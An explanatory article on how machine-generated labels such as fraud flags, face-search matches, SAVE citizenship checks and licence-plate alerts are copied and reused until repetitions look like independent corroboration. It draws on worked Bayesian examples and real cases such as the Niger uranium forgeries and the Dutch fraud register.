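# Confirmation Loops in Automated Decisions: How a Machine's Label Comes to Look Like Independent Agreement

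## What a confirmation loop is

A confirmation loop is a process in which people or computer systems reuse or repeat a machine's inference, and somebody then counts the repetitions as new support for it. The inference, called a label, may be a fraud flag on a benefit claim, a match from a face-recognition system or a risk category in a medical file. A label becomes a record once an organisation stores it where others can read it and act on it without seeing how it was produced. The same label may then appear in a second database, a letter and a witness's statement, and each appearance looks like another source that agrees with the rest. A reader who meets the label for the third time is likely to feel surer of it than he did the first time, even though nobody has observed anything new.

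A small calculation shows how large the mistake can be. An invented benefits agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 (2 per cent) commit fraud. Its computer program flags 80 per cent of the claimants who commit fraud and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If an officer opens a file and finds a flag, how likely is it that the claimant is committing fraud?

Only about 14 per cent of the claimants the program flags have committed fraud, even though it flags 80 per cent of those who do. It flags 160 of the 200 who commit fraud and 980 of the 9,800 who do not, so 160 of its 1,140 flags are right and roughly six in seven flagged claimants are honest. A flag is still useful because it raises the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to 14.

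The usual measure of what such a report is worth is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For the flag this is 0.80 divided by 0.10, which is 8. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 49, and 8 / (8 + 49) is the same 14 per cent.

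Now suppose the agency sends its flags every night to the housing office and the debt-collection department. The officer checks both and finds the claimant flagged in each. These two entries are copies of the agency's flag and add no new evidence, but if he treats all three as independent reports, he multiplies the odds by 8 for each one. The second entry brings the odds to 64 to 49, a probability of about 57 per cent, and the third brings them to 512 to 49, about 91 per cent.

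His arithmetic would be right if three separate programs, with unrelated errors, had each examined the claimant. Each new program would then flag most of the remaining fraudsters again but clear nine in ten of the honest people whom the earlier programs had wrongly flagged, whereas copying an earlier flag clears no one.

| Flags the officer finds | If each came from an independent program | If all are copies of one flag |
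|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 1,140 are fraudsters (14%) | 160 of 1,140 (14%) |
| 2 | 128 of 226 (57%) | 160 of 1,140 (14%) |
| 3 | 102 of 112 (91%) | 160 of 1,140 (14%) |

An officer who believed the 91 per cent would expect about 1,040 fraudsters among the 1,140 people with three flags, and there are 160. Put in terms of likelihood ratios, a copy is worth exactly 1. Once the agency has flagged the claimant, the housing office's entry appears whether he is guilty or innocent, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds where they were. (Reports that share only some of their errors are worth something in between, and their mathematics needs more than this one multiplication.)

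The loop has six steps. In *inference*, the program scores the claim and produces the flag. In *entry*, the agency writes the flag into the claimant's file, usually without the 10 per cent error rate. In *copying*, the entry reaches the housing office. In *reuse*, another system takes the flag as data. For example, the housing office's program for predicting rent arrears has "fraud flag" among its inputs and now rates the claimant high-risk. This is harder to recognise than a plain copy because the output has a different name and scale and comes from a different department. In *repetition*, people and machines restate the conclusion in their own words, as when a caseworker writes to a landlord that the man is known for irregularities. In *counting*, somebody adds these statements up. The first five steps can all happen without a confirmation loop, as when an office copies the flag, marks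 it as a copy and gives it no extra weight.

The counting is legitimate only if the reports are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. The true answer has to be fixed because two good detectors will often agree simply because both are usually right. The first test is whether, among honest claimants, a false flag from one detector makes a false flag from the other more likely. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, the errors are unrelated for honest claimants, and the same check is then needed for guilty claimants whom a detector misses. For the housing office's copy, the chance of a false flag rises from 10 per cent to 100 when the first detector has wrongly flagged the claimant.

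A second idea, the evidence root, helps trace where the agreement came from. It is the original observation or document from which one or more reports descend. The flag, the housing office's entry and the caseworker's letter all have the same root, the claim data that the program scored once. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) expresses this with sets. The evidence starts as {e₀} and stays {e₀} however many times it is relayed, and only a new observation enlarges the set. Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks have also found relayed evidence being counted as new, and they call this fault data incest.

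Designers of software agents with long-term memory call this false corroboration. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term for cases where an agent retrieves several summaries or snippets of one upstream source and treats them as a consensus. It offers a formal rule against this: two reports count as independent only if each traces back to at least one root source that passes an acceptance check, and they have no accepted root in common. A report with no traceable origin therefore corroborates nothing. The rule works well for copies and paraphrases but less well for shared habits of error. Two programs trained on the same old cases may score different documents and make the same mistake about both, so separate roots, though necessary for independence, do not guarantee it.

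Simulations also show that roots matter more than the number of reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), whose title borrows the computer-security term for one party posing as many, compared two ways of pooling sixteen reports across 300 simulated worlds. When all sixteen came from a single root, the method that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for a method that accounted for their origins. The gap closed as the number of separate roots rose towards sixteen. The overconfidence came from assuming that the reports were unrelated, and a large number of reports did no harm by itself.

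### Errors, biases and self-fulfilling predictions

Several other failures of automated decisions look similar from outside, the simplest being a single error. If the program flags an honest claimant, and an officer reads the flag once and weighs it at 14 per cent, the system has made a mistake but no loop has formed. A loop can also form around a correct flag, and the officer then reaches the right conclusion with far more confidence than his evidence justifies.

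Bias in the original training data is a different fault, and it causes errors before a loop begins. Suppose the program learned from past investigations that had concentrated on one neighbourhood, and as a result wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest claimants who live there instead of 10. For claimants in that neighbourhood, the likelihood ratio is 4, and one flag means about an 8 per cent chance that the claimant is dishonest. The officer who assumes 14 per cent is wrong before anyone has copied the flag. A loop can still form around a program with no such bias, but bias makes the loop worse because each repetition multiplies a figure that was already too high.

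A confirmation loop differs from a self-fulfilling prediction, which changes the outcome. For example, if an agency stops a flagged claimant's payments and he takes undeclared work to cover the rent, the prediction comes true. In a confirmation loop, the files change even though the claimant may do nothing different.

### Circular reporting and the Niger uranium papers

People had this problem before machines did. Intelligence officers and journalists call it circular reporting, in which one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and is mistaken for agreement among several sources. A much-cited case is the claim, which circulated in Washington and London in 2002, that Iraq was buying uranium from the West African state of Niger. Forged papers recorded a sale of 500 tons of yellowcake, a lightly refined uranium ore. The US Senate Intelligence Committee examined the affair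 and published its *Niger Conclusions* in July 2004. Some of the circularity is well documented, but some remains in dispute, including the part that matters most for the British government.

A single foreign intelligence service gave the CIA a report in October 2001 and two more in February and March 2002. The February report contained what purported to be the text of the sales agreement. About a week later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued a paper saying that Niger had signed, without assessing whether the information was credible. Both agencies were relying on the same source. The CIA still recognised this at the time. According to its own chronology, preserved in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, it wrote on 14 February 2002 that the information came "exclusively" from one foreign service and still needed corroboration.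 In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the American embassy in Rome, and the CIA recognised them as the basis of the February report.

The next episode, involving France, most closely resembles the case of the officer and his three files. In November 2002 a French Foreign Ministry official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and indicated that French officials believed it. A second government therefore seemed to support the claim. In February 2003 American officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, that "two streams of reporting" suggested such an attempt, but said they could not confirm the reports. In March the IAEA's Jacques Baute told the US mission that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents. The chronology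 that the Office of the Vice President circulated includes all of this but does not specify what the two streams were, so the French reporting may or may not have been one of them.

The French episode is also less clear than it seems, partly because the account comes from an American note of what an IAEA official said about a third party. Alain Chouet, who ran the weapons-proliferation division of France's foreign intelligence service, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* (2006). He said his technicians had inspected the papers in 2002 and seen at once that they were fakes. The ministry may not have known about the spy service's findings.

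The CIA's attempt to check the story produced new evidence instead of only repeating the old. In February 2002 it sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger with a question that seems to have come from the forged agreement. A former Nigerien official told him that the country had signed no uranium contract with any rogue state since 1997, but also that he believed an Iraqi delegation in 1999 had been interested in discussing yellowcake. The *Niger Conclusions* record that most analysts thought Wilson's report made the original claim more credible, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it supported its own view that Niger was unlikely to sell. Most analysts therefore treated a statement that no contract existed as partial confirmation of a contract. They misread new evidence, which is a different mistake from counting old evidence twice, though the earlier reports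 may well have made that misreading easier.

The Senate committee concluded in its *Niger Conclusions* that, until October 2002, analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq might be seeking uranium in Africa. Its criticism begins with that month's National Intelligence Estimate, in which the American intelligence agencies jointly overstated what they knew by writing that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to procure uranium ore. The CIA made no effort to obtain copies of the papers when they surfaced in Rome. After it did obtain them, neither its analysts nor the Defense Intelligence Agency's looked closely enough to see the obvious faults, and both agencies kept publishing the claim. By July 2004, neither had issued a correction outside its own agency.

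It is harder to establish how far the circularity extended beyond this. The phrase "classic case of circular reporting" comes from an unnamed American intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times, not from an inquiry, and the newspaper's own review traced the seemingly independent reports back to the forgeries. At least one report may not fit that account. In November 2002 a West African businessman told a US Navy investigator in Marseille that barrels of Niger uranium were waiting for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin. An American attaché went to look and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton. The tip was wrong, but it could still have originated independently of the forgeries, and nobody followed up with the businessman to find out where he got it.

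The sharpest disagreement concerns Britain. Its government published the claim in September 2002, and President Bush named Britain as his source in the State of the Union address the following January. The Butler Review, the official British inquiry, judged the intelligence credible. According to extracts printed by the Los Angeles Times (2004), it did so because Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, several different sources indicated that they went to acquire uranium, and uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. The review added that the British government did not have access to the forged documents when it made its assessment.

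The export figure makes the story plausible but doesn't show what the Iraqis wanted. The point about the documents proves less than it seems to, because a government can rely on a document it has never held. The CIA had a report containing the purported text of the agreement eight months before the documents themselves reached the Rome embassy. The Los Angeles Times reported that the man who peddled the forgeries had told an Italian newspaper that Italy's spy service passed the dossier to the British. Italian authorities denied any part in forging or spreading it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched for weapons programmes, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium after 1991. That counts against the claim, but it does not show where the British got it. The "several different sources" would answer the charge of circularity if they had separate origins.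 But British officials told the IAEA that they could not share the intelligence because it belonged to another government. Without its lineage, the recorded chain from the conclusion back to the original evidence, no outsider can tell whether the sources had separate origins.

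## How an inference becomes a record and spreads

Most programs that assess people produce a score, and the organisation chooses a threshold above which the score becomes a flag. Suppose the invented benefits agency's program scores every claim from 0 to 100, and the agency flags anyone who scores 50 or more. All 1,140 flagged claimants now have the same entry in their files, although the evidence against them differs a great deal:

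| Score | Claimants flagged | Fraudsters among them | Probability of fraud | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 73.5 |
| 70–89 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 12.3 |
| 50–69 | 740 | 40 | 5% | 2.8 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 160 | 14% | 8 |

An officer who sees only the word "flagged" has to give every flagged claimant the same 14 per cent. That is more than twice the right figure for the 740 claimants in the lowest band, about two-thirds of the total, and far too low for the hundred at the top. No later reader can recover the score from the flag. The threshold also separates claimants with nearly equal scores, since one who scores 49 has a clean file and one who scores 51 has a fraud flag.

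The entry may also omit the program's version, the threshold in force, the date and the reason for the flag. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold to 40 in the spring. The program will catch more fraudsters but also flag many more honest people, so a flag from May will be weaker evidence than one from January. Without the version and threshold, the two entries will look the same. The date also matters because people's circumstances change after the program scores them. The reason for the flag is the only part a claimant can answer, for example by showing that the undeclared bank account that triggered it is his father's.

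Once all this is lost, a reader cannot tell an inference from an observation. The word "irregularities" can appear in the same field whether a caseworker found a claimant working on a building site or a program compared his claim with old ones. A Florida lawsuit alleges a similar loss in a police investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, an officer treated a face-search program's list of possible matches as a near-certain identification of one man, Robert Dillon.

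After an inference is entered in a record, it gets copied, and the method of copying largely determines whether a later correction reaches the people who use it. When several offices look up the same entry in a shared database, the owner can correct it once and everyone who looks again will see the change. An office that receives an export keeps the old version until somebody sends a new one. A summary shortens the entry, and the qualifications are usually the easiest words to cut. Pasted text keeps the wording but can lose the author and the date, which makes an old statement look new.

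### The SAVE citizenship check

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a US government service that officials once used mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expanded it so that states could check whole voter rolls for non-citizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune investigated the expansion using government emails, interviews and data from county election offices, and published their findings in February 2026.

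A state uploads its voters' details, including full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE first looks up each voter's citizenship in data from the Social Security Administration. If those data do not show a citizen, DHS searches other databases, where it can be hard to find and match everything the government holds on one person. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and audits have repeatedly found the Social Security Administration's citizenship data to be outdated or incomplete. Many of the wrong flags therefore probably began with entries that were accurate when they were made, and later readers needed the dates of those entries to judge whether they still held.

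In November 2025 Brianna Lennon, who runs elections in Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 voters whom SAVE had flagged as potential non-citizens. When she checked the registration forms, she found that the second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and one of her staff had initialled the form. In January the state sent a revised list that dropped 41 of the 74 names (55 per cent). The other 33 were still unconfirmed, and the state acknowledged that even the new lists might not be final. In St. Louis County the number of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133.

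The lists Missouri sent to its counties already included one round of corrections. The state had run about 6,000 voters through SAVE, choosing people it had some reason to think might not be citizens. In early November, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of DHS that runs SAVE, wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and attached amended results. Missouri told its counties that it would work to verify the flags, and instructed them to block the flagged voters from voting in the meantime.

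The matching was automated, but people took every step that gave the match its effect. State officials chose to upload the names, pass on unconfirmed results, and have the voters blocked before they were checked. Election officials in the city of St. Louis chose differently and, on their attorney's advice, changed nobody's eligibility. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the findings, he said that was a "good point". His spokesperson said that state law allows officials to change a voter's status during an investigation, but the laws she cited do not directly address investigations of citizenship.

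The meaning of the flag also changed as it passed from DHS to the state and then to the county. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged that the system cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He described it as a tool that either verifies citizenship or leaves the question to the state. By his account, a flag means that DHS could not confirm that the voter is a citizen. Missouri listed the flagged voter as a potential non-citizen, and the county then marked the voter as ineligible on its voter roll. Each claim was stronger than the one before, though no one had learned anything more about the voter.

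Missouri's election integrity director wrote to USCIS to ask why SAVE had identified a voter as a non-citizen in October but as a citizen in a later search. USCIS replied that DHS had obtained passport data between the two searches. It added that some of the most accurate information, held in DHS's own files, was still out of reach because searching them requires an immigration number that the system cannot always find. The second result deserved more weight because it rested on better data, but the director evidently could not tell that from the results themselves.

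In Texas, officials checked the entire roll of more than 18 million voters and announced 2,724 potential non-citizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them, saying it is not an investigative agency. Some counties then asked the Texas Department of Public Safety about the flagged voters, which the state had not done. The department requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driving licence. That proof is a separate source of evidence, and it often contradicted the flag. In Travis County, 11 of the 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the department.

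Denton County's results are the most informative because its staff found separate evidence both for and against the flags. Of 84 flagged voters, 12 proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Those 14 forms corroborate the flags. The other 58 cases stayed open, and the county removed everyone who missed the deadline for sending proof, though its elections administrator feared that some were eligible. Someone who later finds such a removal in the file could easily take it as confirmation of the flag, but citizens also ignore official letters, so a missing reply is weak evidence that a voter is not a citizen.

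Slightly more than 5 per cent of flagged voters proved to be citizens in the 97 Texas counties that supplied data, against 55 per cent in Boone County, Missouri, but the two figures are hard to compare. The Texas figure is a minimum, because it counts only people whose citizenship somebody had established and leaves out everyone who never answered. The Boone County figure also draws on a later search with better data.

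Both figures also depend on how rare the true cases are, as with the benefits agency's fraud flags. Seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported roughly 4,200 flags, or about 0.01 per cent. If SAVE wrongly flagged only one citizen in 20,000, it would produce about 1,750 false flags among that many voters, more than two-fifths of the flags reported.

USCIS later told PolitiFact that SAVE had processed more than 59 million voter queries since its relaunch. The New York Times had reported in January that federal officials referred about 10,000 people for further investigation, out of 49.5 million registrations checked. These referrals create another way that a flag could seem to gain support. A federal investigator who looks up one of these people in Missouri may find that the county has blocked him from voting. An investigator who takes the block as the state's own finding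 counts a single DHS lookup twice. The reporting on SAVE documents the entry and copying that would make this mistake possible, but it does not show that anyone has made it.

### The Dutch fraud list

People played a larger part in the Dutch tax authority's fraud list from the start. Employees of the Tax and Customs Administration stored suspicions of fraud in this register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or Fraud Signalling Facility, from 2013 until the tax authority shut it down in February 2020. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the list and put the number of people on it at more than 270,000. In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax administration 3.7 million euros.

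A suspicion that an employee types in loses its origins at entry in the same way, though it is not strictly a label because no machine inferred it. FSV held signs of possible fraud, but also requests for information that other public bodies had sent to the tax authority. If the police or a municipality asked about a taxpayer, the question could become an entry about him. An official who later saw his name in this fraud register might well conclude that somebody had found something suspicious. If the official then learned that the police were also interested, he would seem to have two sources, when the police enquiry might be the only reason for the entry.

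The data protection authority found that the tax administration had no legal basis for the register and had not defined its purpose in advance. Two smaller parts of the fine are more relevant to how a record outlasts its evidence. The authority imposed 750,000 euros because the register contained inaccurate and outdated information, and 250,000 euros because the tax administration had kept the information too long. A suspicion that had been investigated but not confirmed could therefore stay on file and look the same as one that nobody had yet examined.

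The authority said that being on the list could have severe consequences for people wrongly included, and that some could not get a payment plan or debt relief. Such a refusal adds a new official document about the same person. A reader who does not know why the tax office refused the request may take the document as a second sign that something is wrong with the person's finances.

### Licence-plate alerts

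American police forces use networks of roadside cameras, many from the company Flock Safety, to photograph passing cars. Software reads the plates, compares them with a hot list of plates that police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. A plate typed into the hot list can therefore lead to a police stop a thousand miles away. Two cases from 2026 show how an entry can spread and two different ways it can go wrong.

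In late June, the motoring journalist Joel Feder was test-driving a Range Rover in Minnesota with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. A different plate, 34 03 DTM, had gone missing from a dealer in Los Angeles. New Jersey prints the middle two digits smaller than the rest, and whoever entered the missing plate left them out and wrote "34 DTM". The camera software did not register the small digits either, according to Feder's account, quoted from The Drive in Techdirt's *false positives* archive. It matched his car to the entry and alerted police, who followed the alerts for days before boxing him in with four police cars outside a shop in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis.

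The shortened entry fits any plate of the form 34 ## DTM, of which there are a hundred. An officer told Feder that four other cars of this kind had been tracked around Minnesota that week. The small print on the plate had probably led both a person in California and a camera in Minnesota to drop the same digits, which made their readings appear to agree independently. If either had kept the digits, the readings would have differed. The later alerts showed police where the car was, but each came from comparing the same plate with the same entry, so none was further evidence that the car had stolen plates.

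Accounts differ on who made the entry. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* blames the Los Angeles County sheriff's office and says it marked the plate as stolen when the owner had reported it only as lost. Feder wrote that the Los Angeles Police Department would have to correct its report and update Flock's system. The difference matters to a driver who wants the alerts to stop, because only the agency that owns the entry can correct it for everyone.

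Kyle Dausman, a driver in Colorado, has a worse version of the same problem. Police keep stopping him over a warrant for another man whose plate resembles his. Jason Lyons, the police chief of Cherry Hills Village, told the television station 9NEWS that Colorado plates use both the letter O and the numeral zero, and that whoever entered the warrant had entered the plate both ways. Jalopnik, which relays the interview, attributes the stops to a data-entry error, but Lyons said the double entry "wasn't a mistake". It may have been a deliberate precaution against a camera confusing the two characters. If so, it helped police avoid missing the wanted man but ensured that Dausman's plate would match the warrant too.

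Lyons suppressed the alerts for Dausman's truck in his own village, but the entry stayed on the hot list, where every other police force could still match it. The Gilpin County courts and sheriff's office told Dausman that he could get his plate removed if he gave them the name of the suspect on the warrant, but nobody will tell him the name because the investigation is still open. The sheriff's office told 9NEWS that the warrant belongs to the Colorado State Patrol, while the State Patrol said that it belongs to Gilpin County and that only the county can fix it. European data-protection law generally requires an organisation that corrects a record to tell those who received it, but such a duty is of little use until an organisation accepts responsibility for the record.

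In both cases a person made the entry, machines read the plates, compared them with the list and sent out the alerts, and officers decided how to respond. The police in Plymouth could have compared the whole plate on the Range Rover with the entry and seen that they did not match. Dausman's plate would pass that check because it matches the entry exactly, so officers could tell that the warrant was for someone else only by checking the driver's identity. At Dausman's second stop in Cherry Hills Village, the officer remembered him from the first and quickly let him go, but that correction existed only in the officer's memory.

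In other stops, the error occurred at different points. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2, and the altered number matched that of a stolen vehicle. Police held him at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police handcuffed a mother and several children because the number on their car's plate matched a stolen one. The number was right, but the officers acted on the number alone. The stolen plate was a motorcycle plate from another state, and either detail would have ruled the car out.

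It is hard to know how often this happens. Jalopnik estimates 200 million errors a month by applying a 1 per cent error rate to 20 billion monthly scans. That is a fair estimate of misread plates if the accuracy claim holds, but a poor guide to wrongful stops, because most misread plates will match nothing on a hot list. It would also leave out Dausman's case, in which the software reads the plate correctly every time.

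### Duplicated text in medical notes

In medicine, most copying happens within a single patient's file. Doctors and nurses paste from earlier notes to save time, which electronic records make easy. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured the practice in about 104 million notes on nearly two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They found that 50.1 per cent of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33 per cent for notes written in 2015 to 54 per cent for notes from 2020.

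Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from somebody else's. Copying from somebody else bears more directly on confirmation loops. If a cardiologist pastes a diagnosis from a junior doctor's admission note, the file contains the same diagnosis under two names, and a third doctor may take it as the opinion of both. Some copying is appropriate, since a patient's allergies should appear in every note. A doctor who checks the allergy list with the patient before pasting it has made a new observation, but readers cannot tell from the text alone whether she checked.

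Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note adds a machine's inferences to this material. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found unsupported content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and judged 44 per cent of these errors to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At that rate, if errors fell at random, about one in four notes of twenty sentences would contain at least one.

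The two results together do not show that half of these errors will end up in later notes. Steinkamp and colleagues counted duplicated words without checking whether they were true, and Asgari and colleagues graded each note separately without tracking errors into later ones. Errors may spread more slowly than other text if doctors notice and delete invented statements more often than accurate ones, or faster if doctors find a fluent, well-organised draft easier to paste than their colleagues' shorthand. To find out, researchers would have to mark the errors in a set of AI-written notes and look for them in the same patients' files months later.

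### A police report that outlived an expungement order

A court can order an organisation to delete a record, but the deletion has to reach every copy. A recent case in Jacksonville, Florida, shows this problem and how far a conclusion can depart from a machine's answer when someone first enters it in a record. The case involves an innocent man, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager whom reporters call Nick to protect his identity.

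A man on a dating app sent two photographs to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He had taken the photographs from Nick's Facebook page. Police ran them through a face-search system that holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs and is open to 221 agencies, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The system returned a candidate, and deputies arrested Nick.

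The face search seems to have worked. The photographs did show Nick, but the program can only compare faces and had no information about who held the phone. The deputies turned "this is a picture of Nick" into "Nick sent this picture", and a more accurate program would still have allowed the same mistake. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the lead officer relied on artificial intelligence to reach a conclusion instead of investigating fully, but did not act dishonestly. Evidence about the account itself, such as who had opened it and from where, would have been independent of the face match.

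After the arrest, prosecutors charged Nick with a crime, and once he posted bail a court ordered him to live apart from his two young children, one of them an infant. To an employer or a neighbour, the arrest, charge and court order would look as if three institutions had independently found reason for concern. All three traced back to two photographs that another man had copied from Facebook.

A judge later ordered the case expunged, which means the authorities should remove it from their records. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, shows the judge's order alongside a police report that should have been removed under it but was not. Even when the authorities carry out an expungement, people the order does not cover may already have copies. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, Robert Dillon's arrest record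 is gone, but his mugshot is still online.

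## How the label returns as data

Organisations also feed their stored records into computer programs, so a label can cause errors in those programs as well as mislead the people who read it. Another program may take the label as an input, or the organisation may treat it as the correct answer when retraining the program that produced it. The label may also determine where officials look for evidence, and therefore what they find.

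Researchers call all of these feedback loops. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by which part of the process a decision changes. A *sampling loop* changes who deals with the system. For example, non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that keeps mishearing them, leaving the developer with recordings of native speakers only. An *individual loop* changes the person, a *feature loop* changes what the data show about them, and an *outcome loop* changes what happens to them before anyone records it. A *model loop* changes the data on which developers train or test the next version of the program.

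| How the label returns | Example at the benefits agency | Does anyone observe something new? | Type of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an input | The housing office's program reads the fraud flag | No | Feature |
| As the true answer | The agency retrains its program on unchecked flags | No | Model |
| As a guide to the search | Investigators visit only flagged claimants | Yes, but only about the people they visit | Model |
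| By changing the outcome | A claimant loses his payments and takes undeclared work | Yes, but the label helped cause it | Outcome |

The classification groups retraining and searching together because both alter the training data, but they need different remedies. Retraining on unchecked flags adds answers that may be wrong to the training data, while a guided search can produce correct answers about an unrepresentative group of people.

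### The label as an input

Suppose the housing office's program for predicting rent arrears rates every claimant with a fraud flag as high-risk, along with 5 per cent of everyone else, chosen for reasons unconnected with fraud. The rating then applies to 81 per cent of fraudsters and 14.5 per cent of honest claimants, a likelihood ratio of about 5.6, so it is informative to an officer who sees nothing else. An officer who has already seen the flag learns nothing more about fraud from the rating, just as with a plain copy. If he multiplies the flag's likelihood ratio of 8 by 5.6 anyway, he puts the probability of fraud at 48 per cent when it is still 14 per cent.

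A program can make the same mistake if an analyst sets its weights by hand. It might add points for the flag and again for the undeclared bank account that caused it, counting the account twice. A program that learns its weights from past cases with reliable answers usually avoids this, because the flag improves the prediction very little once the account is in the data. But those weights reflect how informative the flag was in those past cases. If the agency later lowers its threshold, which makes each flag weaker evidence, the housing office's program will keep using the old weight until somebody retrains it.

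Two programs can also keep each other's labels in place. Suppose the benefits agency starts using the housing office's ratings and adds 15 points to the fraud score of anyone rated high-risk. A claimant scores 52, including 12 points for an undeclared bank account, and the agency flags him because the threshold is 50. The flag makes the housing office rate him high-risk, which raises his fraud score to 67. He then proves that the account is his father's and the agency removes the 12 points, but he still scores 55 and keeps the flag. Without the housing office's rating he would score 40, and he has that rating only because of the flag.

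Credit scoring is a common example of a feature loop. A lender approves a loan, the borrower repays it, and his credit score rises. The repayment is new evidence about him. But Pagan and colleagues point out that a loop would also exist if the score rose merely because the lender had approved the loan. The next lender would then treat the first lender's opinion as a fact about the borrower.

### The label as the true answer

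Developers train a prediction program on past cases with known answers and retrain it as new cases arrive. This becomes a problem when some of the new answers come from the program itself. For instance, the benefits agency might record every flagged claimant who fails to appeal as a proven fraudster. The retrained program would then give higher scores to people who resemble these claimants, although nobody had established that the claimants did anything wrong.

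Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The data covered about 31,000 stays of at least 48 hours between 1996 and 2019, and about 10 per cent of the patients died. The researchers imagined that doctors gave palliative care instead of treatment to anyone a program predicted would die, so some patients who would have survived died. They therefore changed the recorded outcome from survival to death wherever the program had wrongly predicted a death, then retrained it on the altered records. They didn't change the outcome where the program had wrongly predicted survival, because those patients would have been treated and died anyway.

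An altered entry has the same effect on the program whether a patient died from lack of treatment or a clerk copied the prediction into the outcome field. The simulation therefore also applies when an organisation retrains on labels nobody checked.

In the main experiments, the researchers set the program's threshold so that it wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors (the false positive rate). After every update they reset the threshold to keep the rate at 20 per cent, as a hospital might, but they had to measure the rate on records the program had already altered. When they tested the program on patients whose outcomes had not been altered, the false positive rate kept rising.

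A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round brings 1,000 new patients, of whom 900 would survive with treatment. The program wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, and the hospital records all 180 as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. The retrained program again predicts death for patients like the 180, since the records now show that such patients die. Because its threshold has been reset, it also flags 20 per cent of patients like the 720 survivors. That adds 144 wrong predictions, for a total of 324.

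| Round | Survivors wrongly predicted to die | True false positive rate | Rate the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 of 900 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 324 of 900 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 439 of 900 | 49% | 20% |
| 4 | 531 of 900 | 59% | 20% |

The errors accumulate because the hospital allows another 20 per cent of a shrinking group each time and never moves anyone back. In practice, errors would grow more slowly than in the table if older, unaltered records stayed in the training data.

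A common measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve), may not reflect this damage. It is the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In one of the experiments, it stayed steady while the program predicted death for more and more survivors. The program can also seem to improve. If it correctly predicts 70 of the 100 real deaths in the first round, it will appear from the altered records to have predicted 250 of 280, or 89 per cent. Adam and colleagues suggest treating a significant rise in this percentage after deployment as a sign of a feedback loop.

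One precaution is to stop updating the program. A program trained on the records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on altered records, but worse than one updated every year on unaltered records. Retraining on all the data, old and new, slowed the growth in false positives, while retraining on the past year's data alone was among the worst methods. Earlier research on the same hospital had favoured retraining on the past year's data because it adapted the program quickly to a new record system.

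The false positive rate rose much more slowly when the simulated doctors accepted only some of the predictions than when they accepted all of them. In another test, the doctors trusted the program less as its error rate on the original training records went up. This helped with one type of program but not with another. The second type made fewer errors on those old records even as it got worse on new patients, so the doctors trusted it more.

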